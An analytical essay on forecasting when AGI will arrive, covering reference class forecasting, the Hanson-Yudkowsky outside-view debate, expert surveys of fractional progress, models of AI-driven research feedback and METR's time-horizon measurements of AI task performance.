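In an interview excerpted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman traced the idea of a reference class to an experience about fifty years earlier. His team was writing a textbook on decision-making for Israeli schools, and its members, including an expert on curricula, expected to finish in about two years. When Kahneman asked the expert how similar teams had fared, he recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, and Kahneman's team ended up taking eight.

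Psychologists have found the same error in smaller tasks. LessWrong Wiki's *Outside view* cites a 1995 review by Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross, in which people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before, and both groups finished three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline, ignoring their own base rate. They said they usually finished one day before, and they did so again.

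Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish researcher who studies large projects, helped turn the idea into a procedure. The encyclopedia article *Reference class forecasting* gives three steps: find a class of similar past projects, find the distribution of their outcomes, and compare the new project with that distribution. In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two colleagues reported that almost nine in ten of 258 transport projects cost more than planned, and that rail projects went over by about 45 percent on average. In 2004 he helped write guidance for the British government under which railway planners were to add 40 percent to their estimates if they could accept a 50 percent chance of going over budget, and 57 percent if they wanted to reduce that chance to 20 percent.

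From 2011 to 2015 the psychologist Philip Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, competed in a US intelligence research agency's tournament to forecast political and economic events. About an hour of training, which included advice to look for comparison classes, made forecasters 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained ones. The training also covered other techniques, so the improvement can't all be attributed to that advice. Most of the questions closed within a year or so, and Tetlock's earlier research had found that experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead.

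In all these settings, forecasters had many similar cases to learn from, new cases came from much the same process as the old ones, and forecasters soon found out whether they were right. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), Yudkowsky compares predicting a student's next essay to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. Nobody has built AGI before, and forecasters disagree about which past cases came from a similar process. Someone who compares it with the wrong ones may not find out for decades.

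### One event, many classes

Every event belongs to many classes, and their base rates can differ widely. The logician John Venn described this difficulty in 1866, and philosophers now call it the reference class problem. The blog post *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (taw, 2009) gives the example of climate science, which is probably right if classed as mainstream science but probably wrong if classed as a scientific-sounding prediction of doom. Even when people agree on a class, they can disagree about what belongs in it. One commenter objected that the failed predictions of doom had never been a scientific consensus and that taw was confusing science with media coverage.

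When reference classes conflict, a common remedy is to combine them. One commenter gave the example of meeting a bear, which is probably harmless as a land mammal but probably dangerous as a carnivorous predator. Large carnivorous land mammals are a better class than either, and there are enough of them to provide a base rate. But each added condition leaves fewer cases. The class of technologies that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human fits AGI perfectly, but it has no members and so can't provide a base rate.

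Peter de Blanc, commenting on Yudkowsky's essay *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), expressed the problem in terms of probability theory. Let H be the claim that an event will happen by some date, I the facts that define the reference class, and D everything else the forecaster knows about the case. Bayes' rule then gives

P(H | D, I) = P(H | I) × P(D | H, I) / P(D | I).

A pure outside view uses only the base rate, P(H | I). Moving a fact from D to I changes the base rate but not the left-hand side, so someone who weighed the remaining facts correctly would reach the same answer from any class. The choice of class matters because people often stop at the base rate, or do not know how much to adjust it for the other facts.

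The reference classes that people propose for AGI give different forecasts. Davidson's class of ambitious technologies suggested about a 4 percent chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036. Someone who thinks of AGI as an overdue promise might compare it with fusion power, which suggests another long wait. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. In 2022 an American laboratory got more energy from a fusion reaction than its lasers had delivered to the fuel, but no fusion plant supplies a grid yet.

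A reference class of overdue promised technologies makes them look hopeless because it drops each one that arrives. In 1990, a computer chess champion was 22 years overdue by Simon and Newell's forecast, and it left the class when it arrived seven years later. A fairer class would include every technology that was ever ten years late, so that forecasters could count how many eventually arrived.

Using major economic transitions as the reference class gives a more dramatic forecast, because Hanson's growth modes suggest another enormous acceleration, perhaps this century. His use of this class started the best-known argument about outside views of AI.

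### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Hanson and Yudkowsky had already argued about outside views on a mailing list. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, claimed that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. He thought the method needs cases that are almost like repeated draws from the same distribution, and that people tend to choose analogies after deciding what they want to conclude. Hanson proposed a reference class of events that someone had predicted while insisting that nothing similar existed. A researcher could count how many of them happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky replied that anyone who chose this class would already have a good idea of what it would show, and asked why they shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N.

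Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, argued that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view usually improves on them, just as simple linear models often beat expert judgment. But researchers tested those models on repeated cases, such as medical diagnoses and students' grades, so their success is weaker evidence for using outside views on unfamiliar cases.

The argument resumed in June 2008 with *Outside View of Singularity*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias. He counted four times that a faster mode of growth had appeared: animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago, and industry about 200 years ago. He wrote that the world was perhaps overdue for another and would be substantially overdue in a century. The change would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week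 to month. Early adopters had gained less of an advantage over everyone else with each transition, so he expected only moderate inequality and did not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world. He also warned readers to expect excuses for treating AI as an exception.

Yudkowsky replied with a dialogue in *The Outside View's Domain*. Plato argues that the living must come from the dead, because waking comes from sleeping. An invented critic, Phaecrinon, answers that life might be more like a candle, which burns out and doesn't relight. Plato treats every difference Phaecrinon mentions as the kind of excuse managers make when their projects run late. Phaecrinon says that two people who each think their own reference class is obvious cannot settle the matter, whereas people who disagree about how something works can at least test their ideas. Plato ends with a good reply, that an inside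 view isn't more accurate just because it is easier to argue about.

Hanson answered in *Parsing The Parable* that he had never claimed his was the only or best outside view, or that it trumped every inside view. He thought the two approaches were usually of roughly comparable value. Uncertainty makes it harder to choose a reference class, but also harder to choose the factors in a causal model and their values. In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky ranked precise inside views first, such as an aerospace engineer's calculations, then outside views with many cases, then imprecise inside views. He admitted that he had nothing like an engineer's precision about AI. Hanson agreed that comparisons get less useful as cases differ more, but he saw no sharp cutoff beyond which they become useless.

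That November, in *The Weak Inside View*, Yudkowsky explained when he would trust an imprecise inside view over a trend. Moore's Law, the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, depends on engineers who think at human speed. He would expect progress to speed up if much faster minds took over the work, however long the old trend had lasted, though he would not say by how much. He asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth modes did not continue. Hanson put the chance that it would not continue at a quarter to a half, which is a sensible amount of doubt about a pattern with four cases.

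Yudkowsky seems to have introduced the name "reference class tennis" in a 2009 comment on taw's post. In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, he used it to describe three ways of classifying self-improving AI. taw had grouped the idea with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson had grouped it with farming and industry. Yudkowsky compared it to the origin of life and the start of human design, which would imply that anyone expecting business as usual will look far too cautious. Whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled their precedent. Hanson objected that he had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's arguments and was not trying to end the conversation.

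Yudkowsky was right that experiments on shopping and homework do not show that growth modes can predict AI, but his alternative gives no date. When a commenter on *The Weak Inside View* complained that nobody can refute a prediction without a date, Yudkowsky asked whether he should pretend to know when he didn't. His answer was honest, but it doesn't much help a government or funder decide how urgently to prepare. They may be better off with a crude base rate than with nothing, as long as they keep looking for other evidence. Yudkowsky's 2008 dispute with Hanson was also mostly about how fast and how unequal the change would be, so either man's success on those questions would be weak evidence that he was better at predicting when the change will start.

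### What people now call an outside view

Hanson's four transitions are quite far from Flyvbjerg's 258 transport projects, yet people describe both as outside views. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, listed other practices he had heard people describe this way:

- extending a trend
- reasoning by analogy
- averaging several methods with intuitive weights
- correcting for a suspected bias
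- deferring to experts or markets
- distrusting claims that sound strange

Cotra's biological anchors model appeared on both this list and his list of things people call inside views. He guessed that only about 20 percent of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

Kokotajlo's main complaint was that people trust these practices because of research that tested a different one. Suppose someone thinks AI researchers are too excited about their field and adds ten years to their forecasts in the name of the outside view. In the original method, past forecasts and outcomes determine the size of the correction. This person has made up the size and ignored any biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo also objected to making one inside forecast and one outside forecast and averaging them by intuition, which he said was neither Tetlock's advice nor the lesson of the tournaments. He liked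 reference classes and gave Davidson's as an example of using them properly, but he wanted people to stop saying "inside view" and "outside view" and name the method they meant.

One reviewer of the post replied that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "capitalism", and that this is a poor reason to give them up. The reviewer thought it would be enough to ask what someone means by "outside view". Another reviewer agreed that the term had made Hanson's argument sound stronger than it was, but still found the distinction between outside and inside views useful. For this reviewer, taking an outside view means looking for patterns, taking an inside view means looking for mechanisms, and neither is automatically better.

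Defenders of the term also argue that most people still pay too little attention to base rates, so discouraging a phrase that reminds people to look for them could do harm. Tetlock's forecasters had to choose among many possible reference classes and still did well. This is decent evidence that people can handle this problem on questions about the next year. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because Tetlock's forecasters could learn from their mistakes.

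Kokotajlo is right about AI forecasts, where the practices on his list can give very different answers. Extending a trend in what AI systems can do may suggest AGI within a few years, while distrusting strange claims suggests it is far away. Someone who says only that AGI is unlikely "on the outside view" has not given a reason others can check.

### Tests for a reference class

A reader who isn't an expert on the subject can still test a reference class, first by checking whether the forecaster fixed it before knowing what it would show. Flyvbjerg's data pass this test for a new railway, because planners can look up the figures without choosing the cases themselves. With AGI, someone has usually picked the class with the question already in mind. Writing down the rule for inclusion first and having someone else find the cases reduces this problem, but the rule must be strict enough to settle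 which cases count. A commenter on *The Weak Inside View* thought that multicellular life, sex, the first tools and writing should count alongside Hanson's four transitions, and adding them would change the average wait for the next one.

The class should also include failures. If Kahneman's colleague had mentioned only the teams that finished, Kahneman's team would have learned to expect seven to ten years of work, but not that it had a 40 percent chance of never finishing. Davidson's most informative class also omits failures, which he tried to correct for by lowering his estimate. A class of overdue promises omits successes instead.

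The number of independent cases determines how precise a base rate can be. If an outcome occurred in 25 of 100 independent cases, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 17 to 35 percent. If it occurred in one of four, the interval runs from less than 1 percent to 81 percent, which rules out very little. Cases that share a cause provide less information than the same number of independent cases, so ten projects delayed by the same recession are closer to one case than to ten.

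| Class | Fixed before its answer was known? | Failures included? | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transport projects (Flyvbjerg) | Yes, for a new project | Cost overruns yes, abandoned projects no | 258 |
| Ambitious technologies (Davidson) | No | No | 11 |
| Overdue promises such as fusion | No | Yes, but successes drop out | No agreed list |
| Growth transitions (Hanson) | No | False starts are missing | 4 |
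| Beliefs in a new world (taw) | No | Yes, but successes may be missing | Many, loosely defined |

No reference class proposed for AGI is nearly as good as the class of transport projects. The proposed classes can still be useful, but their weakness is a good reason not to let any one of them decide a forecast.

It also helps to check whether a conclusion holds under different reference classes. For the ten years to the end of 2036, Davidson's calendar-year estimate gives about a 3 percent chance of AGI, and Laplace's rule gives about 12 percent. Hanson did not state a yearly probability, but if a new growth mode has a 50 to 75 percent chance of starting within a century, and a constant annual chance, it has a 7 to 13 percent chance of starting within ten years. AGI by 2036 is unlikely under all three classes. The estimates differ more for the rest of the century, since Davidson's central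 estimate was a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2100, while Hanson's comparison suggests that a new growth mode is more likely than not by about then.

The agreement about 2036 is weaker than it looks because all three calculations leave out what researchers have learned about building AI and what their systems can already do. In de Blanc's terms, these facts are in D, and they could move a low base rate a long way in either direction.

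## What do arguments about how AI research works imply for timing?

AI researchers know things that base rates don't include, such as how quickly their subfields have advanced and which problems they still can't solve. People have used this knowledge to argue both that human-level AI is centuries away and that progress could soon accelerate sharply without any new chips.

### The share of the distance covered

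In *AI Progress Estimate*, a 2012 blog post, Hanson guessed that research on probability in AI had covered 5 to 10 percent of the distance to human-level ability in the previous twenty years, with no noticeable acceleration. This was the area he knew best. He had worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993 and had just attended a conference on the subject. A few others who had been in the field for twenty years roughly agreed. Hanson wrote that if other areas were similar, human-level AI was probably at least a century away at current rates of progress, and perhaps a great many centuries.

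If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in T years and keeps the same speed, it needs another T(1 − f)/f years to cover the rest. Covering 10 percent in twenty years leaves 180 years to go, and covering 5 percent in that time leaves 380.

Hanson kept asking experts until 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5 percent for analogical reasoning, Claire Cardie 20 percent for language processing, and Aaron Dollar less than 1 percent for robotic grasping. Boi Faltings said computers had already passed human level at solving constraint satisfaction problems twenty years earlier. Hanson asked people to judge each field as researchers had conceived it at the start of the period, because anyone looking back can redefine a field around whatever went well. This was sensible, but he had only about fifteen answers, mostly from people he happened to meet.

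A larger survey of machine learning researchers in 2016 included a similar question. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated both sets of answers, assuming that progress continues at a constant speed and that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level.

| Who answered | Median wait from 2020 | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's experts, about 15 people | 372 years | 2392 |
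| 2016 survey, all 107 usable answers | 36 years | 2056 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield (8 people) | 142 years | 2162 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the subfield (38 people) | 86 years | 2106 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the subfield (69 people) | 24 years | 2044 |

Experienced researchers may give longer waits because their answers average a slow early period with a faster recent one, and 67 percent of the 2016 respondents said progress was accelerating. AI Impacts notes that newcomers may also overrate the progress they have seen. The answers are imprecise, too. People who named machine learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, while people who named a narrow subfield implied 44, even though the whole field can hardly reach human level before its parts.

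The assumption of constant speed matters far more than the exact percentage. If speed doubles every d years, the total time t needed to cover the distance satisfies

2^(t/d) = 1 + (2^(T/d) − 1)/f.

The table applies this to a field that had covered 5 percent of the distance between 1992 and 2012.

| Speed of progress | Wait from 2012 | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 380 years | 2392 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 68 years | 2080 |
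| Doubles every 10 years | 39 years | 2051 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 21 years | 2033 |

If the rate of progress doubled every 20 years, the second decade would have brought roughly 40 percent more progress than the first. Probably no one could notice such a difference from memory, yet this acceleration shortens the wait by more than 300 years. The experts' impression of steady progress is therefore too imprecise to support a forecast of centuries.

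Extrapolating from "current rates of progress" also assumes that hardware keeps improving at its current rate. Computing had been getting roughly ten times cheaper every eight years, and the experts' estimates describe what their fields achieved while that was happening. Another 372 years of that trend would make computing around 10^48 times cheaper. The cost of training GPT-3 would then buy about 10^71 FLOP, whereas Cotra's highest anchor was 10^41. Physical limits would stop the trend long before that. Anyone who replies that compute is not the bottleneck, because nobody would know what to do with it, needs a separate reason to think the missing ideas will take centuries.

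Language processing has moved much faster than the method implied. Cardie's estimate of 20 percent progress in twenty years implied that 80 years of work remained in 2013, but by 2026 language models could translate, summarise and answer questions well enough to meet most of the aims the field had in 1993. Robotic grasping is a better example of slow progress. The early advances did not change Hanson's mind. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still put AI at least a century away and thought it unlikely to arrive without much warning.

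### Counting insights

The Median Group, a small research group, tried to count discoveries instead of asking researchers how far they felt they had come. *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, an EA Forum post, quotes the group's premise that AI advances by accumulating insights, which improve what systems can do without using more resources. The group argued that more computing power alone would not be enough.

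According to Epoch AI, the group listed discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, a 1997 design for neural networks that handle sequences, and fitted a straight line to their number since 1945. The user then supplies a probability distribution for the share of the necessary insights that researchers have already found. One option is a Pareto distribution, which leaves a lot of probability for very large totals. If researchers have found n insights, the chance that AGI needs more than x in total is (n/x)^α, where a smaller α means a longer expected search. Assume for simplicity that the n insights arrived at a steady rate over T years. The chance that researchers find the rest within t more years is then

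1 − (T/(T + t))^α.

When α is 1, this becomes Gott's formula, t/(T + t). If insights arrive at a steady rate, counting them therefore adds little to counting years, unless the forecaster has evidence about how many are needed.

Epoch AI reports that the model gives a 4 percent chance of transformative AI or AGI by 2030, 8 percent by 2050 and 15 percent by 2100, with a median after the year 3000. With a start date of 2019, the formula above comes close to these figures if α is about 0.24. That value implies a 58 percent chance that researchers have found less than a tenth of the insights they need. If α were 1, that chance would be 10 percent, and the chance of AGI by 2050 would be 30 percent instead of 8. The late median comes almost entirely from a guess about how many insights are still missing, which nobody can count.

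The assumption that progress follows a straight line is also questionable. It may be too optimistic, because the easiest insights may already be gone, or too pessimistic, because more researchers may find insights faster. If the number of researchers has grown exponentially while discoveries have come at a steady rate, each discovery must be taking more effort. Progress would then slow if the field stopped growing. Of the total weight Epoch AI's staff placed on explicit models, they gave this one only 3 percent and biological anchors 50 percent.

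The forecast is still unresolved, but its premise has held up less well. GPT-3 was essentially a larger GPT-2, yet it could write working code and hold a conversation, while GPT-2 mostly rambled. Later advances, such as training models to reason at length before answering, could be counted as major insights, so the result depends heavily on who decides what counts.

### When several steps must come in order

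A forecaster may think that AGI needs a few particular advances, each of which depends on the one before. Suppose each step has a constant chance of success per year and takes m years on average. With k steps in sequence, the average total wait is k × m years, and the chance of finishing within t years is the chance that a Poisson variable with mean t/m is at least k. The table keeps the average total wait at 30 years and changes only the number of steps.

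| Steps in sequence | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 63% | 86% |
| 3 | 8% | 58% | 94% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 54% | 99.5% |

More steps make both very early and very late arrival less likely, because good and bad luck tend to cancel. This is a reason to doubt a short forecast if the steps are sequential. If researchers can work on three steps that average ten years each at the same time, the average wait falls from 30 years to about 18, and the chance of finishing within ten years rises from 8 to 25 percent. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy used independent achievements that can be pursued at the same time.

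The calculation also assumes that the steps' durations are unrelated and that the forecaster knows their average. But if one step goes quickly, perhaps because AI systems have become useful assistants, the next will probably go quickly too.

Epoch AI describes a model with the same difficulty, which forecasts whole brain emulation, a detailed simulation of a human brain. Emulation needs enough hardware, a project that can afford it, a good enough scan of a brain, and enough neuroscience to interpret the scan. The model draws a date for each from a probability distribution and takes the latest as the date of emulation. It gives a 25 percent chance of emulation by 2050 and a median date of 2064. It treats the four dates as independent, although better scanning would help neuroscience. Emulation is also only one route to transformative AI, so a delay in one of its steps need not delay the other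 routes.

### Abilities that current methods may lack

Arguments that AI lacks something essential are usually claims about such steps, and some are much easier to check than others. In 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when somebody pushes it, because he thought no text explains this. GPT-4 answered the question correctly the following year. The example was already public, and developers can train on famous failures, so a fair test needs new questions of the same kind. But language models now answer many such questions correctly, and LeCun was clearly wrong to say they would never learn this.

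LeCun has also argued more generally that errors compound. If a model makes a fatal mistake with probability e at each step, its chance of getting through n steps is (1 − e)^n. With an error rate of 1 percent, that is 37 percent for 100 steps and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that mistakes are independent and that the model can't notice and repair them. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where one unrepaired mistake can ruin a proof. By 2026, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, leading models generally outperformed people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem. The models still had low pass rates on complex debugging, so compounding errors may be a real weakness without setting a fixed limit on what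 models can do.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of deep learning, has offered much clearer tests. In 2022 he listed five things that he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029:

- follow a film and explain what is going on
- answer questions about a novel, including the characters' motives
- cook competently in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
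- turn any written mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

He offered to concede a bet on AGI if AI managed three of them. In late 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed on a longer list of ten tasks, to be judged at the end of 2027. As of October 2026, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen still looks hard, while AI has come much closer on code and proofs. Both lists use words such as "reliably" or "arbitrary", so the judges may have to decide whether success on most cases is enough.

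Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's computer vision work for self-driving, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought AI agents lacked several abilities, including continuing to learn from what people tell them and using a computer well. He expected researchers to solve these problems, but only with a lot of work. He also compared AI with self-driving cars, where each additional "nine" of reliability takes about the same amount of effort, whether going from 90 to 99 percent or from 99 to 99.9. He recalled that Tesla gained perhaps two or three nines in about five years. At that pace, four more would take seven to ten years. Karpathy did not present his date as the result of this calculation, but the calculation shows how an argument about missing abilities can lead to a date.

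| Claim | Named test? | Deadline | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2022: a text model will never learn that objects move with a table | Yes | Never | Wrong within about a year |
| LeCun: errors make long answers go wrong | Partly | None | Much weaker than the formula implies |
| Marcus, 2022: five tasks beyond AI | Yes | 2029 | Open |
| Karpathy, 2025: AGI needs about a decade | Abilities listed, without a pass mark | About 2035 | Open |
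| LeCun: language models alone will not lead to human-level AI | No | None | Cannot be scored yet |

Only one specific test in the table has been settled, which is too few to conclude that critics are always wrong. LeCun's general claim could still be true despite his mistake about tables, because a model can learn facts about objects from text and still fail in unfamiliar physical situations. Developers have also added images, tools and reinforcement learning to language models, which makes it harder to say what "language models alone" would have done.

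A list of current weaknesses has the same problem as the class of overdue technologies, because each weakness drops off the list once a system overcomes it. To predict a date from the list, a critic has to estimate how long the remaining weaknesses will take to overcome, and the best evidence is how long earlier ones stayed on the list. Nobody seems to have compiled those times for a representative set of claimed weaknesses.

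### AI that does AI research

The argument for much faster progress also starts from the research process. If AI systems can do AI research, better systems will do more of it and produce still better systems. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any human would certainly set off an "intelligence explosion" this way. This isn't certain, because each improvement may also make the next one harder to find.

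Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare these two effects in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine that AI can do every task in AI research while the amount of hardware stays fixed. Let S be the quality of AI software, defined so that doubling S doubles how much research the same chips can do, and let R be all the research done so far. They define r as the number of times S doubles when R doubles, so that

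S is proportional to R^r.

Each doubling of S requires 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But twice as much research now gets done per month, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. Progress accelerates if

r > 1.

With an r of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last. If the first took a month, software would still improve about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With an r of 3, each doubling takes only 63 percent as long as the last, and if the first again took a month, S in the equation would become infinite in less than three months. But r would have to fall as software approached physical limits, though Eth and Davidson see no reason why those limits should lie just above human ability.

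Eth and Davidson estimated r from past progress. Epoch AI's central estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. After adding gains that efficiency figures miss, such as better prompting and new capabilities, they put r at roughly 1 to 4.

### Why experiments may hold it back

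Those estimates come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year, so some of the progress that r attributes to research may have come from hardware. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only a tenth of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments.

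A simple extension shows what is at stake. Suppose research output is proportional to L^a × E^(1 − a), where L is the amount of thinking that researchers do, E is the number of experiments and a is between 0 and 1. If AI multiplies L but E stays fixed, the condition for acceleration becomes

a × r > 1.

If r is 1.4 and a is one half, their product is 0.7 and progress slows down. Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If that compute requirement falls as fast as S rises, the condition returns to r > 1. AI researchers could also design experiments more carefully and learn from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Allowing for fixed hardware, Eth and Davidson lowered their estimate of r to between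 0.5 and 2, so progress could either speed up or slow down.

The objection is stronger if some ideas work only at large scale. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms for the first stage of training had improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5-fold at small ones. In an extreme case, new algorithms would help only until they needed more training compute than was available, and AI systems would then stop improving however many ideas researchers produced.

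Training also takes time, and if every new model needs months of it, models cannot improve every few days. Eth and Davidson think this would probably delay the acceleration without preventing it, because developers could use some of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden also account for the initial boost from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns from having many researchers work in parallel.

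### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen once AI can do all the research. In September 2026 Tom Cunningham and colleagues asked in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether today's partial automation already makes progress self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate even without more human researchers or training compute. Their condition is

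r × u × c > 1,

where r is again the return to research, u is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point of AI ability, and c is how many points better algorithms add. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They set r to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5, so a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency adds 6.5 points. The condition then requires u to be above 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

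Cunningham and colleagues estimated u by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that a comparable recent model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them four times as productive. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no boost, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Reaching 15 percent would require an almost twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be strengthening.

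The conclusion is sensitive to r. One cited estimate is that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that figure without changing the others raises r to 2.1 and lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, below the 9 percent. But research effort has probably also grown faster recently, which would push the threshold back up, and the 9 percent is probably too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, technical workers reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times. Over 16 points, that is only 2 to 4 percent per point. The evidence therefore favours "not yet", but the margin is too uncertain to be very reassuring.

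AI companies hold the best evidence, but most of what they publish is self-reported. Anthropic says its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also compared its models with human researchers on deciding what to do next in a project. Claude models from 2025 did better half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time. This comparison is relevant to the claim that AI lacks research taste, but Anthropic chose it and has a commercial interest in the result.

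Faster programming speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers also do other work. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, making it four times as fast makes the whole job only 1.6 times as fast. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. Tools have improved a lot since then, so the trial is weak evidence about productivity in 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust surveys. Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

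Waiting for visible acceleration might not settle the question either. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a measure, similar to an epidemic's reproduction number, that compares the strength of the feedback from self-improvement with the rate at which research gets harder. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress speed up, just as an outbreak can be growing while cases are still few. Extra money and chips can also produce rapid progress while the number is below 1.

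### From faster research to a date

Faster AI research may not bring transformative AI correspondingly sooner. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* separates abilities that help improve algorithms from those that matter to the wider economy. AI may advance quickly on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while remaining poor at messier work. Some gains also run out. For example, if two processes each account for half the cost of training and AI makes one of them free, the total cost only halves. Progress would then slow until AI could improve the other process too.

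The feedback argument also gives no date by itself. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* describes, Davidson's 2023 model and a later one by Epoch AI took the compute requirement from biological anchors and used feedback to shorten the wait. A forecaster could instead start from any estimate of the work remaining. If that work would take W years at today's pace, and the pace doubles every d years from now on, the wait becomes

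d × log₂(1 + W × ln 2 / d).

If the pace of research doubles every five years, work that would take 10 years at today's pace takes about 6, and work that would take 100 years takes about 19. A tenfold difference in estimates of the remaining work then changes the date by only 13 years, so whether research keeps accelerating can matter more than how far away AGI looks today.

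## Can one extrapolate what AI systems do instead of the chips they run on?

The feedback formulas need an estimate of how much work remains, and a trend in what AI systems can do might supply one. Such a trend is hard to plot because developers beat most benchmarks, or standard tests of AI ability, within a few years, and scores on the next, harder test don't continue from scores on the last. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that forecasters in 2025 could not predict the benchmark scores of 2027's systems, because nobody had yet built tests hard enough for them. METR got around this in March 2025 by measuring the difficulty of every task in the same unit, the time a person takes to complete it.

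### From timed tasks to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method. METR's researchers assembled 170 tasks that a computer can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a software developer about a second and the longest take an expert a working day or more. The researchers timed skilled people on the tasks, or estimated the time where they had no measurement. They ran each AI system on the tasks repeatedly and recorded how often it succeeded. They then fitted a curve of success against task length, and defined the system's time horizon as the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The horizon does not measure how long the system can work unattended, and a system with a two-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes a person two hours.

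The curve has the form

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 percent horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. The 80 percent horizon, for example, is h divided by 4^(1/b). According to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, METR's first measurement of GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent but only 25 minutes at 80 percent, which makes b about 0.8.

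In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simpler curve. If a system has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate halves each time the task length increases by h, so p is 2^(−t/h). The two curves are close for tasks shorter than the horizon. For a task four times as long as the horizon, Ord's curve gives a 6 percent chance of success, and METR's, with b equal to 1, gives 20 percent. METR has few tasks long enough to show which curve is right for the best systems.

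### The series and its doubling time

In January 2026 METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The table combines figures from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

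| System | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Over 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours |
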